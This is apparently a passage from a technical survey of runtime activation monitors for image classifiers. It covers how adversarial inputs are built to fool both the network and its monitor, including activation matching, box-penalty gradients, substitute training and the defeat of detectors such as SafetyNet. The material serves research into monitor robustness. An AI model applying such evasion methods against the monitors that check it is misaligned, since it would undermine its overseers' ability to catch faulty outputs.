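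Because each neuron sums its inputs, the network is also sensitive to coordinated changes. In the example, 100 changes of 0.003 in the same direction lower each neuron by 0.3. If each pixel moved up or down at random by the same amount, most of the changes would cancel and the typical effect on a neuron would be only 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues consider training with random noise an inefficient way to prevent adversarial examples for the same reason.

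Researchers disagree about how well this account describes deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples mainly to the networks' nearly linear behaviour. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* argues that FGSM crosses many linear regions, and that this refutes the explanation's basic assumption.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another mechanism. A network can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, if most features are absent from most images. The features then share neurons, so each one slightly activates others. Negative constants in the neurons suppress this interference when it is small, but an attacker can combine many small interferences until the total is too large to suppress. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found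 support for this mechanism in toy models and vision transformers. Its experiments show that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

For a monitor, the accounts similarly imply that many small contributions, none of them conspicuous in the image, can add up to a large change in a late neuron. The practical question is how precisely an attacker can control the whole activation vector.

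### Giving one image the activations of another

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, found that this control can be very precise. They started with two photographs, a source and a guide, which usually showed unrelated things. They then searched for an image I that looks like the source but has the hidden activations of the guide:

minimise ‖φ(I) − φ(guide)‖², subject to ‖I − source‖∞ < δ.

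Here φ(I) is the vector of activations in a chosen layer, and δ is the perturbation budget. The experiments mostly used δ = 10 on the 0 to 255 colour scale, and the change was barely perceptible at that size. The objective didn't include class labels.

Most of the experiments used Caffenet and photographs from ImageNet. Sabour and colleagues tested more than 20,000 pairs of source and guide images on the last hidden layer, FC7. They measured success by dividing the distance between the altered image's activations and the guide's by the original distance between the source's and the guide's. A ratio of 1 means the altered image got no closer to the guide, and 0 means their activations are identical.

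| Network and layer | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 15 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network, second convolutional layer | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Trained network, FC7 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Random orthonormal weights, FC7 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

At δ = 10, the attack removed an average of 88% of the distance in FC7, but only about a third in the second convolutional layer. An early layer therefore retains much more evidence of the source image. In a separate test with 100 random pairs at FC7, Caffenet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's label.

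The altered images' activations were also typical of those near the guide's. In 71% of the pairs tested on Caffenet, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in FC7. Sabour and colleagues fitted a local statistical model to the vectors around the guide, and the altered image's vector matched the model about as well as natural images' vectors did. A second test, based on the directions to neighbouring vectors, gave the same result.

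Attacks that aimed only for a wrong label produced less typical activation vectors than attacks that aimed for familiar activations. These vectors were not close to their nearest neighbours and fitted the local model poorly. The label attacks also kept more of the source image's active neurons. Sabour and colleagues measured this overlap as the share of neurons active for either the source or the altered image that were active for both. In FC7, the overlap was 39% for label attacks and 12% for activation attacks. In the first convolutional layer, it was 94% and 78%. Aiming for familiar activations thus makes an input look more typical inside the network than aiming only for a wrong label, although most label attacks on MNIST already passed a box monitor.

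The example's simple summation only partly explains these results. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source, the resulting images removed no more than about 20% of the distance in FC7, so the network's non-linear behaviour evidently matters. Training seems to matter less, since a network with random orthonormal weights gave nearly the same ratios as the trained one. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the network's structure may be an important factor.

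FC7 is the kind of layer a monitor would watch, because only the class scores come after it. Many of the guides were training images that Caffenet classifies correctly, and a monitor's builder would record vectors from such images. The altered image can therefore have a vector close to one recorded for the predicted class. This failure is more serious than the one in the worked example, where no recorded B vector was nearby. A finer abstraction would have to separate the altered image from the guide. The assumption that similar late activations mean the same class no longer holds.

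Sabour and colleagues didn't run a monitor, however, and a monitor wouldn't necessarily accept an input just because its activations are close to the guide's. A box monitor rejects an input if even one of the 4,096 values falls outside its interval. This can easily happen when the guide itself set the end of an interval, or when a neuron was off in every training image of the class. Enlarged boxes would tolerate some of these deviations. A pattern monitor's decision depends on how many neurons differ in on/off state from the recorded patterns, which can't be determined from the distances.

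The attack didn't always work on small images, which matters because much of the evidence on monitors comes from them. It succeeded with some MNIST handwritten digits and low-resolution CIFAR-10 pictures, but for others Sabour and colleagues had to allow larger changes to the image, until traces of the guide became visible. The attack also often failed in layer FC7 of a Caffenet that had received further training on a data set of photographic styles.

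### Changing the content while the activations stay the same

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) changed the picture while keeping the network's class scores the same, whereas Sabour and colleagues kept the picture and changed the activations. Jacobsen and colleagues define a layer's pre-image as the set of all inputs that produce the same values in that layer. An invariance-based adversarial example is in the same pre-image as the original input, but a person would put it in a different class.

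To construct such inputs exactly, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, in which every final vector corresponds to one image. The final vector has as many values as the image. A few of them, one per class, are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest, which the paper calls nuisance variables. The construction takes three steps:

1. Run one image through the network and keep its class scores.
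2. Run a second image through the network and keep its nuisance variables.
3. Join the two parts and run the network backwards to obtain a new image.

On both MNIST and ImageNet, the new image looked like the second one but had exactly the class scores of the first. The ImageNet network was about as accurate as ResNet18, a standard network. Its first choice was wrong for 29.5% of the validation images, compared with ResNet18's 30.4%. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same failure in ResNet152, an ordinary network that cannot run backwards, by searching for images with matching scores, though the scores matched only approximately.

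The same image can be an adversarial example of both kinds, depending on which image it is compared with. Suppose a slightly altered picture of a car produces almost the same activations as a picture of a dog. It differs only slightly from the original car picture but gets a different prediction, and it differs greatly in content from the dog picture but has almost the same activations. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore describe the attack by Sabour and colleagues as equivalent to the approximate version of their own.

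If two images have identical values in the monitored layer, the network makes the same prediction for both, and the monitor accepts both or rejects both, however tight its abstraction. Jacobsen and colleagues describe unchanged hidden activations in their abstract, but their exact result applies to the class scores. In an invertible network, two different images must differ somewhere in every complete layer. The nuisance variables do change, so a monitor that included them would receive different values. Jacobsen and colleagues didn't test a monitor, so it remains unknown whether those values would fall outside its record.

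The missing information was still in the network. On MNIST, a second classifier that used only the nuisance variables had an error rate of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the original class scores. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which rewards the network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but doesn't reward it for using all the evidence.

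"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" tested this explanation by adding to each MNIST training image one pixel whose position revealed the digit. A standard ResNet made no errors on the training images, but it misclassified 73.8% of test images that lacked the pixel, even though the digits were intact. Training an invertible network with an objective that discourages class information in the nuisance variables reduced its error rate on those test images from 57.1% to 34.7%. If a network relies on one cue, its late layers probably give a monitor little information about the rest of the image.

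Later experiments matched hidden layers directly. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it until its activations in a chosen layer closely matched those of a natural image. They did this for ten image networks and asked people to sort the results into 16 categories. For images matched at the deepest layers, people did little better than chance, and many of the images looked like noise, but the networks still recognised them as the original objects. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) adjusted one image in each random pair until its values in the layer before the output nearly matched the other's. The two images still looked completely different.

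This evidence is closer to what a late-layer monitor reads, but the activations matched only approximately, and neither paper tested a box or pattern monitor. Feather and colleagues also note that a match in one layer persists in all later layers, while earlier layers generally still differ. A monitor on an earlier layer could therefore read differences that are no longer present in later layers.

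These experiments set no limit on how much the image could change, so they are most relevant when an attacker can present any image. A person would often notice that something was wrong with the picture. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, report that an image's content can change without affecting the prediction even when the size of the perturbation is limited. Classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. Making a network less sensitive to small changes can therefore also make it less sensitive to changes that should alter its prediction.

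## How are inputs built to fool the classifier and the monitor together?

An attacker who knows about an activation monitor can search for an image that the network misclassifies and the monitor accepts. Researchers have run such joint attacks on several detectors that read hidden neurons. Most of the attacks succeeded, but they usually had to change the image more than an attack on an undefended network would. The direct evidence on box monitors is weaker. In the main joint attack on them, the monitor accepted every image, but the results do not show that the network misclassified every one.

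### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- An attacker with no knowledge of the detector attacks the classifier alone. This is the monitor-unaware attack.
- An attacker with partial knowledge knows what kind of detector is in place and how its builders trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.
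- An attacker with full knowledge also has the detector's parameters.

An attacker with full knowledge of an activation monitor knows the network's weights, which layer is monitored, and the stored boxes or patterns. An attacker with partial knowledge can build a substitute system from similar data, attack it, and try the resulting image on the real system. This often works because an image made to fool one network tends to fool others trained separately, a property called transfer.

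Carlini and Wagner want a detector's designers to show that it withstands an attacker with full knowledge. If it does, it should also withstand attackers who know less.

### The joint problem

Let f(x) be the class that the network predicts for an image x, y the correct class, φ(x) the vector of watched-layer values, and A(c) the abstraction of class c. Starting from a correctly classified image x, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ such that

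- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε (the change stays within the budget),
- f(x′) ≠ y (the prediction is wrong), and
- φ(x′) ∈ A(f(x′)) (the monitor accepts the prediction).

A per-class monitor switches to a different abstraction whenever the prediction changes, which complicates the search. The attacker can avoid this by choosing a target class t in advance and requiring both f(x′) = t and φ(x′) ∈ A(t). With ten classes, each image has nine possible targets.

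Many attacks look for the smallest successful change instead of fixing a budget. They combine the attacker's aims into one quantity and minimise it:

size of the change + c · (classifier penalty + monitor penalty).

The classifier penalty is zero once t has the highest score, and the monitor penalty is zero once the monitor accepts. The number c sets the weight of the penalties relative to the size of the change. Gradient descent lowers the total in many small steps, calculating at each step how every pixel affects it. This works only if the monitor penalty falls gradually as the activation gets closer to the abstraction, rather than changing only when the monitor accepts.

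### Why boxes are easier to search than patterns

Boxes provide such a penalty directly. If neuron i has the interval from l_i to u_i in the target class's box, the attacker can add up how far each neuron lies outside its interval:

P(x′) = Σ_i [max(0, l_i − φ_i(x′)) + max(0, φ_i(x′) − u_i)].

In the two-neuron network from the worked example, the box for class B runs from 0.5 to 3 on both neurons. If an attacker lowers all 200 pixels from 0.5 to 0.48, the hidden vector is (0.2, 0.2). The network predicts B, but the monitor rejects the prediction because both neurons are 0.3 below the box, which makes P = 0.6. Raising any one pixel by 0.01 reduces P to 0.59, so every pixel has a gradient that leads back towards the box. The vector enters the box when all the pixels reach 0.483, and the network still predicts B there.

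A neuron that is off can interrupt this search because a small change to the image leaves its output at zero. An attacker with full knowledge can instead use the neuron's weighted sum before ReLU, which still changes.

The Hamming distance between on/off patterns doesn't provide a gradual penalty, because it changes only when a neuron switches, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Suppose the attacker lowers every pixel to 0.475. Both sums are then 0.3 below the point at which the neurons switch on, so the pattern is 00. The pattern monitor has stored only 11, so it rejects the input. Raising one pixel by 0.01, or making any other small change, leaves the pattern at 00 and its distance to 11 at 2.

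An attacker with full knowledge can get past part of this obstacle too, by choosing one recorded word of the target class and requiring a positive sum for every neuron marked 1 and a sum of zero or less for every neuron marked 0. In the example, the attacker can then measure the shortfall of 0.3, which shrinks gradually as the pixels get brighter. Choosing the word is harder, because a class may have thousands of recorded words and the attacker doesn't know in advance which of them a small change to the image can produce. Increasing γ gives the attacker more words to choose from.

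An attacker who receives only the monitor's decision doesn't have the sums, so for them the box monitor is also a yes-or-no function with no gradient.

### Optimisation attacks on the box monitor

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar attacked the box monitor in this yes-or-no form. They wrote acceptance and rejection as constraints and asked general-purpose optimisation programs to find the nearest image that satisfied them, measuring distance in the ℓ2 norm or in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. They defined two attacks:

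- The valid-to-rejected attack starts with an accepted image and makes the monitor reject it while the prediction stays the same. This produces false alarms, which could lock a legitimate user out of a face-recognition system.
- The rejected-to-accepted attack starts with a rejected image and makes the monitor accept it, again with the same prediction. Their example is an intruder whom the system then takes for a registered user.

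The rejected-to-accepted attack produces a miss if the original prediction was wrong, as it always is for an image from an unknown class. Unlike in the joint problem above, the attacker doesn't have to change the prediction and only has to make the monitor accept the input.

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar tried four solvers from SciPy, a public scientific software library. SLSQP and COBYLA are local methods that improve a solution step by step near the starting point. Differential evolution and SHGO are global methods that sample more widely. They tested the solvers on two very small networks and two MNIST classifiers. One classifier was trained on two digits and the other on three, and the remaining digits served as unknown classes. For each network, they used 20 random starting points and counted how often a solver found a solution.

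The local solvers failed on the MNIST classifiers. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar attribute this to the 784 pixels of each image, which kept the search close to its starting point, and note that the constraints are strongly non-linear. The yes-or-no form of the constraints probably contributed, since it gives a local method no direction to follow. Differential evolution sometimes succeeded more often than SHGO, but its images were so noisy that a person would easily notice the attack. SHGO gave the best combination of success rate and recognisable digits. It finished in a few minutes, while most of the other runs took 10 to 15 hours.

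These experiments show that an attacker can get past a box monitor without gradients. They don't measure how hard this is for an attacker who uses the penalty P, who would have more information at every step. The failure of the local solvers is therefore not evidence that the box monitor resists local search.

### What the 100% result shows

To fool the classifier and the monitor together, Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar started from adversarial examples. Most of these had already passed the monitor in their monitor-unaware test, and an optimisation attack could then work on the rejected ones. They applied the ℓ1 version of the rejected-to-accepted attack, solved with SHGO, to images altered by the single-step attack FGSM. They report 100% success over 300 MNIST images, but say they had to drop the constraint predict(x) ≠ predict(x0), which requires the final prediction to differ from that of the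 starting image.

The effect of dropping the constraint depends on which image x0 stands for. If x0 is the FGSM image, there is no harm. Suppose FGSM has made the classifier read a 3 as an 8. The attacker wants to keep the prediction 8 and make the monitor accept it, so requiring the prediction to change would work against the attacker. The rejected-to-accepted attack as originally defined also keeps the starting image's prediction. If the attack kept predictions here too, every image that FGSM had pushed into a wrong class stayed there, and the result is close to a full joint success.

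If x0 is the unaltered image, the dropped constraint was the one that guaranteed a wrong answer. SHGO could then succeed by undoing enough of the FGSM change for the network to recognise the 3 again, and the monitor would accept this correct prediction. Such a solution is likely to be close to the FGSM image, because the monitor probably accepts the unaltered image, which differs from the FGSM image only by the FGSM change.

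The monitor accepted all 300 final images, but Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar don't say how many of them the network still misclassified, or how many it had misclassified after FGSM. The result therefore doesn't establish a 100% rate of accepted wrong answers.

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar also don't report the sizes of the changes. They give neither the FGSM budget nor the distances that the solvers reached. Their optimisation problems minimise the change but don't cap it, so a solver can count as successful after a very large change, as the noisy images from differential evolution show. Without the distances, readers can't compare the success rates with those of attacks that have a fixed budget.

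### SafetyNet's claim

In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) tried to use the missing gradient as a defence. They hypothesised that adversarial attacks and natural images produce different activation patterns in late ReLU layers. If so, a detector could recognise attacks from the patterns alone, and an attacker would have to solve a hard discrete problem to evade it.

SafetyNet converts the values of a late layer into a code. One threshold per neuron gives an on/off pattern, and three thresholds give each neuron one of four levels. A support vector machine then compares the code with stored examples of clean and attacked images. Each stored example affects the result only if the new code is very close to it, so a small change to the image usually has no effect on the detector's output. A pattern monitor uses the same kind of code, but its record comes only from clean images.

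Lu and colleagues noticed that adversarial examples with unremarkable patterns usually received low confidence from the classifier, so they added a second check on confidence. On CIFAR-10, this check rejects an image if the second-highest class probability is more than a quarter of the highest. It rejects about 7% of unaltered images.

They also attacked the system themselves. To get usable gradients, they replaced the abrupt thresholds with smooth curves and widened the influence of each stored example. More smoothing makes the search easier but makes the smoothed system a poorer copy of the real one. The table shows their joint attacks on CIFAR-10, each adapted from a standard attack. The second and fourth columns are calculated from the published figures.

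| Joint attack based on | Misclassified | Misclassified and accepted | Share of misclassified images accepted | Misclassified and accepted, with confidence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 attack | 39.5% | 19.7% | 50% | 9.9% |
| ℓ2 attack | 29.6% | 18.7% | 63% | 7.3% |
| Fast (single-step) attack | 24.8% | 6.9% | 28% | 3.4% |
| DeepFool | 96.2% | 22.0% | 23% | 8.3% |

Lu and colleagues emphasise that only 6.9% to 22.0% of the attacked images were both misclassified by the network and accepted by the detector, or 3.4% to 9.9% with the confidence check. These figures are low partly because the network still classified most of the images correctly in three of the four attacks. Of the images that the network did misclassify, the detector accepted 23% to 63%, or 9% to 25% with the confidence check.

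The same experiments show how much the result depends on the attack. Lu and colleagues also attacked an earlier detector, a small neural network connected to the classifier's hidden layers. The joint attack got past it with 1.9% of the images when based on the single-step method and 96.2% when based on DeepFool. Testing only the single-step version would have made that detector look almost unbeatable. SafetyNet's figures have the same limitation, because they cover only the attacks its designers tried, and a better attack could succeed more often.

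Lu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. If an attacker picks an acceptable code and searches for an image that produces it, the suitable images can form several separate regions, which makes the search intractable in general. This is true, but finding an ordinary adversarial example is also intractable in general, and attackers regularly find them with approximate methods.

### SafetyNet's defeat

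A year later, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, got around the missing gradient by attacking a smooth copy of the system. Their attacker can submit images and see the class scores and the detector's output, but doesn't know the parameters of either the classifier or the detector. The attack has four stages:

1. Add random noise of various strengths to the images, submit them to the real system and record its outputs.
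2. Train two substitute networks to reproduce the class scores and a third to reproduce the detector's probability score. The noise teaches the substitutes how the outputs change in the neighbourhood of each image.
3. Use the gradients of the substitutes to search for a small change that fools both the classifier and the detector.
4. Check each candidate on the real system, and keep it only if the classifier is wrong, the confidence ratio is below 0.25 and the detector accepts.

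SafetyNet's code was unpublished, so Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt the system for MNIST. Their detector, which was about 95% accurate, sorts the value of each neuron in the first fully connected layer into one of four levels. The attack succeeded on 98 of 100 images that the system had originally classified correctly and accepted. The changes had an average ℓ2 norm of 3.37, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

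An ℓ2 distance of 3.37 is not tiny for an MNIST image. It would change each pixel by 0.12, or about 31 of 255 grey levels, if spread evenly over all 784 pixels. Against an undefended MNIST classifier, the same method needed an average of 1.57, and the Carlini–Wagner attack with full knowledge needed 1.25. SafetyNet therefore seems to have made the attack harder by requiring a change at least twice as large, although the two classifiers may not be exactly comparable.

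The average ℓ2 distance of 3.37 is still moderate by the usual standards for MNIST. The single-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used, with ε = 0.25, can produce a distance of up to 7. But 3.37 is close to 3.81, the average at which Carlini and Wagner judged that people begin to notice the manipulation, and some of the 98 images probably exceed that level.

The attack refutes the claim that hiding the gradient makes a joint attack impractical, at least for this rebuilt system. It doesn't directly contradict the published CIFAR-10 figures, which come from a different network and data set, but nothing suggests that CIFAR-10 would have been safer. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, most detectors that forced attackers to make larger changes to MNIST images had much less effect on CIFAR-10. A more important difference for a pattern monitor is that it returns only acceptance or rejection,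 whereas SafetyNet's detector gave the attacker a graded probability. Without that probability, training a good substitute would be harder.

A defence that removed useful gradients from the classifier itself failed in a similar way. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image then change the activation pattern abruptly, so the gradient at any single point is useless. Tramèr and colleagues recovered the overall trend by averaging the gradients at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. The defence's designers had reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for their best version, which they also trained on adversarial examples. The new attack reduced this to 0.16%.

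### Other detectors that read hidden layers

Lu and colleagues used a detector for comparison from *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017). Metzen and colleagues attached a small network to an intermediate layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it to distinguish clean images from attacked ones. The detector was right more than 80% of the time against attacks that targeted only the classifier and pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

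Metzen and colleagues were also among the first to describe a joint attack on their own detector. The attacker maximises

(1 − σ) · J_cls + σ · J_det,

where J_cls is large when the classifier is wrong and J_det is large when the detector takes the attacked image for a clean one. The number σ, between 0 and 1, divides the effort between the two aims. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30% and the detector's accuracy nearly to chance, although no colour value moved by more than one step out of 255.

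Metzen and colleagues then retrained the detector on joint attacks, generating new ones throughout the training. The retrained detector's accuracy stayed above 70% for every value of σ, which is an improvement but still means that up to three in ten decisions are wrong. They tested it only on the type of attack they had used in training.

Carlini and Wagner included the original detector in their study of ten detection methods. The results for the three methods that read hidden-layer values are the most relevant to activation monitors.

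| Detector | Values it reads | Attack on the classifier alone | Joint attack with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector network by Metzen and colleagues | An early block of layers | CIFAR-10: caught 81%, with false alarms on 28% of clean images | Succeeded; average ℓ2 change rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Series of linear classifiers | Main components of each convolutional layer | First classifier caught 62% on MNIST and 56% on CIFAR-10, with false alarms on 37% and 40% | None reported |
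| Density estimate | Last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: succeeded; average ℓ2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.81 |

Carlini and Wagner attacked the detector network by merging it with the classifier into a single function with one extra class, "adversarial". This class has the highest score exactly when the detector flags the input, so an ordinary attack that aims for any of the original classes fools both networks. The resulting images were indistinguishable from the originals. Carlini and Wagner had trained the detector on a fixed collection of attacked images, so their result doesn't cover the version that Metzen and colleagues hardened with joint attacks.

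The series of linear classifiers accepts an image only if every classifier accepts it, so false alarms accumulate. The false alarm rate reaches 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, which makes the detector unusable even without a joint attack.

The density estimate is the closest of the three to a per-class activation monitor. It compares an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of the training images in the predicted class, and rejects the image if too few of them are nearby. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical of their predicted class than the original images did of theirs, even though the attack wasn't designed to achieve this.

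On MNIST, the density estimate did catch such attacks, and Carlini and Wagner needed a joint attack in two stages. They first found an image that fooled the classifier, then adjusted it until its density was higher than that of half the training images. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar later used the same order of steps against the box monitor. Evading the density estimate nearly doubled the change to the image, making it large enough for people to begin to see. A box has a sharper edge than a density estimate but gives the attacker an equally usable penalty, so a similar attack should be possible, though it is unknown how large the change would have to be.

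Several of the other seven methods inspect the image itself, and others retrain the classifier or add randomness to it. Carlini and Wagner defeated each of the ten methods in at least one setting. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with full knowledge could make imperceptible adversarial examples for each method.

### Secrecy and randomness

Keeping the monitor's record secret gives limited protection, as an attack on the density estimate shows. Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the MNIST training data and the attacker the remaining 5%. The attacker built a density estimate from its 5% and attacked that. The resulting images also passed the defender's detector, and they needed no larger changes than when the attacker had full knowledge. An attacker might approximate a set of boxes in the same way. Because a box depends on the most extreme training values, which a small sample is unlikely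 to include, the attacker's boxes would usually be too narrow. This makes the search harder, but the results tend to fall well inside the real boxes.

Keeping a detector network secret added little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained two detector networks on separate halves of the MNIST data, and 84% of the adversarial examples made to fool one also fooled the other. Aiming for higher confidence raised this rate to 98% but increased the average change to the images by 28%.

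Randomness made one of the ten detectors harder to fool. It switches off randomly chosen neurons, repeats the prediction many times and rejects the image if the answers disagree. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked the classifier and this detector together, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Their objective was unsuitable for gradient descent, so they replaced it with one that required each image to fool many fixed versions of the randomised network at once. The success rate rose to 98%. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images had to be about five times larger than usual, but they were still imperceptible.

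*RAID* (Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2020) chooses at random which neurons to monitor. It trains a random forest on the values of 64 hidden neurons, drawn at random from those that respond most differently to clean and attacked images. An extended version has a pool of 32 such forests, each reading different neurons, and picks one at random for every new image. Eniser and colleagues argue that an attacker can't feasibly tailor an attack to the whole pool, because the pool can be arbitrarily large and an image that fools one forest may not fool another.

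They tested the pool only against attacks aimed at the classifier, where it performed almost exactly as well as a single forest, so they argued that it resists joint attacks but did not test this. The argument has some support, since forests provide no gradients and randomness made attacks harder for Carlini and Wagner. But SafetyNet also provided no useful gradients, and attacks on one detector often transferred to another.

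### Copying the activations of a clean image

An attacker can also fool both without modelling the monitor's boundary, by choosing a clean image from another class and altering the input so that its hidden activations match that image's. Sabour and colleagues showed that a slightly altered photograph can have nearly the same hidden activations as an unrelated one, and Tramèr and colleagues later found that matching activations is an effective way to defeat many detectors.

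One of their cases was a detector that adds random noise to the image and checks how much the class scores shift. It relied on a common weakness of standard attacks. Some produce images very close to the boundary between two classes, so that noise easily changes the prediction, and others produce unusually high confidence. Clean images tend to do neither. Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked a clean image x_t of another class and minimised

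‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

where z is the vector of class scores. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The classifier was wrong every time. The detector, whose designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, caught 17% of the attacks in one configuration and 10% in another. When Tramèr and colleagues also made the match hold under random noise, the detector caught none.

This detector was one of thirteen published defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, some of which try to classify attacked images correctly. Nearly all the designers had already tested their defences against attackers who knew about them. Tramèr and colleagues still brought the performance of all thirteen well below what had been claimed, using only known techniques. They think the earlier tests failed mainly because the designers reused attacks built for other defences or chose objectives that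 didn't correspond to a successful attack. No single attack worked on every defence, so they conclude that such tests can't be automated and have to be designed for each one.

None of the thirteen was a box or pattern monitor. To fool one of those, an attacker would have to match the activations of the watched layer instead of the class scores. Against a box monitor, adding the penalty P to the objective would also push any neuron still outside its interval back toward it.

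Training the classifier on adversarial examples can also make matching harder. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that a small change to an image rarely gives it the class scores of an image from another class in such classifiers. They expect their matching attack to be ineffective against these classifiers, and they leave open whether a better attack could fool such a classifier and a detector together.

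## Does a tighter monitor keep such inputs out?

A tighter monitor accepts fewer activations, so an attacker usually has to change an image more before a wrong prediction passes, but it also rejects more correct predictions. Engineers can tighten a box or pattern monitor in several ways. They have mostly tested these methods on images of unknown classes, so the effect of these methods on an attacker is largely inferred. A general theorem about detectors gives reason to doubt that monitors that need so little computation add much protection.

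### How far the attacker has to go

The worked example with two hidden neurons shows how tightening the monitor affects an attack. Each neuron sums 100 pixels, and the network predicts class B when h1 + h2 is below 4. The vectors recorded for B are (0.5, 3), (0.6, 2.8), (3, 0.5) and (2.8, 0.6). The attacker starts with an image of class A whose vector is (2.2, 2.2) and looks for the smallest change per pixel that makes the network predict B and gets the image past the monitor.

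| Abstraction for class B | Smallest change per pixel | In grey levels (of 255) | Vector reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | just over 0.002 | 0.5 | just below (2, 2) |
| One octagon | 0.0045 | 1.1 | (1.75, 1.75) |
| Two boxes, one per cluster | 0.016 | 4.1 | (0.6, 2.8) |

An octagon is a box with additional limits on the sum and the difference of every pair of neurons. The recorded sums for B lie between 3.4 and 3.5, so the attacker has to lower the sum from 4.4 to 3.5. The recorded differences run from −2.5 to 2.5, so the octagon still accepts vectors in the empty space between the two groups. Two separate boxes exclude that space. The attacker reaches one of them by lowering the pixels of the first group by 0.016 and raising those of the second by 0.006.

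The two boxes cover only a tiny part of the single box's area, but an attacker needs to change an image only about eight times as much to get past them. That change is still about half of 8/255, the common limit for attacks on CIFAR-10. The size of the accepted region is therefore a poor measure of protection. A better measure is the distance from an ordinary image of another class to the nearest image that the monitor wrongly accepts.

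Tightening also causes false alarms in the example. Suppose a new image of class B has the vector (0.7, 2.9). The network classifies it correctly and the single box accepts it, but the octagon and the two small boxes reject it.

### More clusters and stricter patterns

In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) examined how the number of clusters affects a box monitor. They built 480 monitors for an MNIST network, covering ten classes, four layers and twelve settings of the clustering threshold. A lower threshold produces more clusters. They tested the monitors on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothes, which the monitors should reject.

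Most boxes in the output layer were too coarse. The monitors rarely rejected a correctly classified digit, but they accepted many inputs they should have rejected. Using more clusters greatly reduced these misses. In most cases, the number of correctly accepted digits began to fall only when the threshold dropped below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so much of the improvement added almost no false alarms. The benefit varied by digit, and for four of the ten the threshold made no difference.

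Clustering can also go too far. If a cluster contains a single training vector, its box is a single point that accepts only an exact copy of that vector. Wu and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting. They also warn that if adding clusters catches more bad inputs only by rejecting more good ones, boxes may be unable to separate the two, or the network itself may mix them.

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar ran the only test of clustering under attack, a small MNIST experiment in which two or three clusters per class caught more adversarial examples than one. Finer clusters would help less against the attack by Sabour and colleagues, which can bring an image's activations very close to those of a real image from another class. Adding a cluster can also let through an activation that the coarser monitor rejected, because k-means regroups the vectors each time and the new boxes need not lie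 inside the old ones.

Reducing γ tightens a pattern monitor. On MNIST, a smaller γ caught more of the network's mistakes but caused many more false alarms. An engineer can also divide each neuron's values into four ranges, using two bits per neuron. Cheng and colleagues point out in their 2023 tutorial that Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. With the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 in ascending order, moving from the second range to the third changes two bits, but moving from the first to the third changes only one.

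Some monitors are looser, to reduce false alarms. One in the tutorial warns only when more than a fixed number of neurons fall outside their ranges. An attacker who knows that number can leave that many neurons outside, choosing the ones that are hardest to bring into range.

### More layers or a different shape

Henzinger and colleagues tested monitors on every combination of the last three hidden layers of their MNIST network. Monitoring more layers produced more warnings, and most of the additional warnings were justified. The last hidden layer alone was precise enough when the network had been trained on many of the ten digits, but when it had been trained on only a few, combining layers detected more unknown digits than any single layer did.

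False alarms can add up across layers. If each of four layers rejects 1% of correct predictions, the combined monitor rejects between 1% and 4% of them, depending on how often the layers reject the same images.

Each additional monitored layer gives an attacker another set of intervals to satisfy with the same small change to the image. An early layer's intervals could be the hardest to satisfy, because Sabour and colleagues could match activations much less closely there than in a late layer. But early layers separate the classes less clearly, so their boxes may be wide and overlap. Henzinger and colleagues tested only unknown digits, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

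It is also unclear which layer to monitor. Wu and colleagues found that the output layer worked best for MNIST, but the fourth layer from the end was usually better for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. They know of no rule that predicts the best layer.

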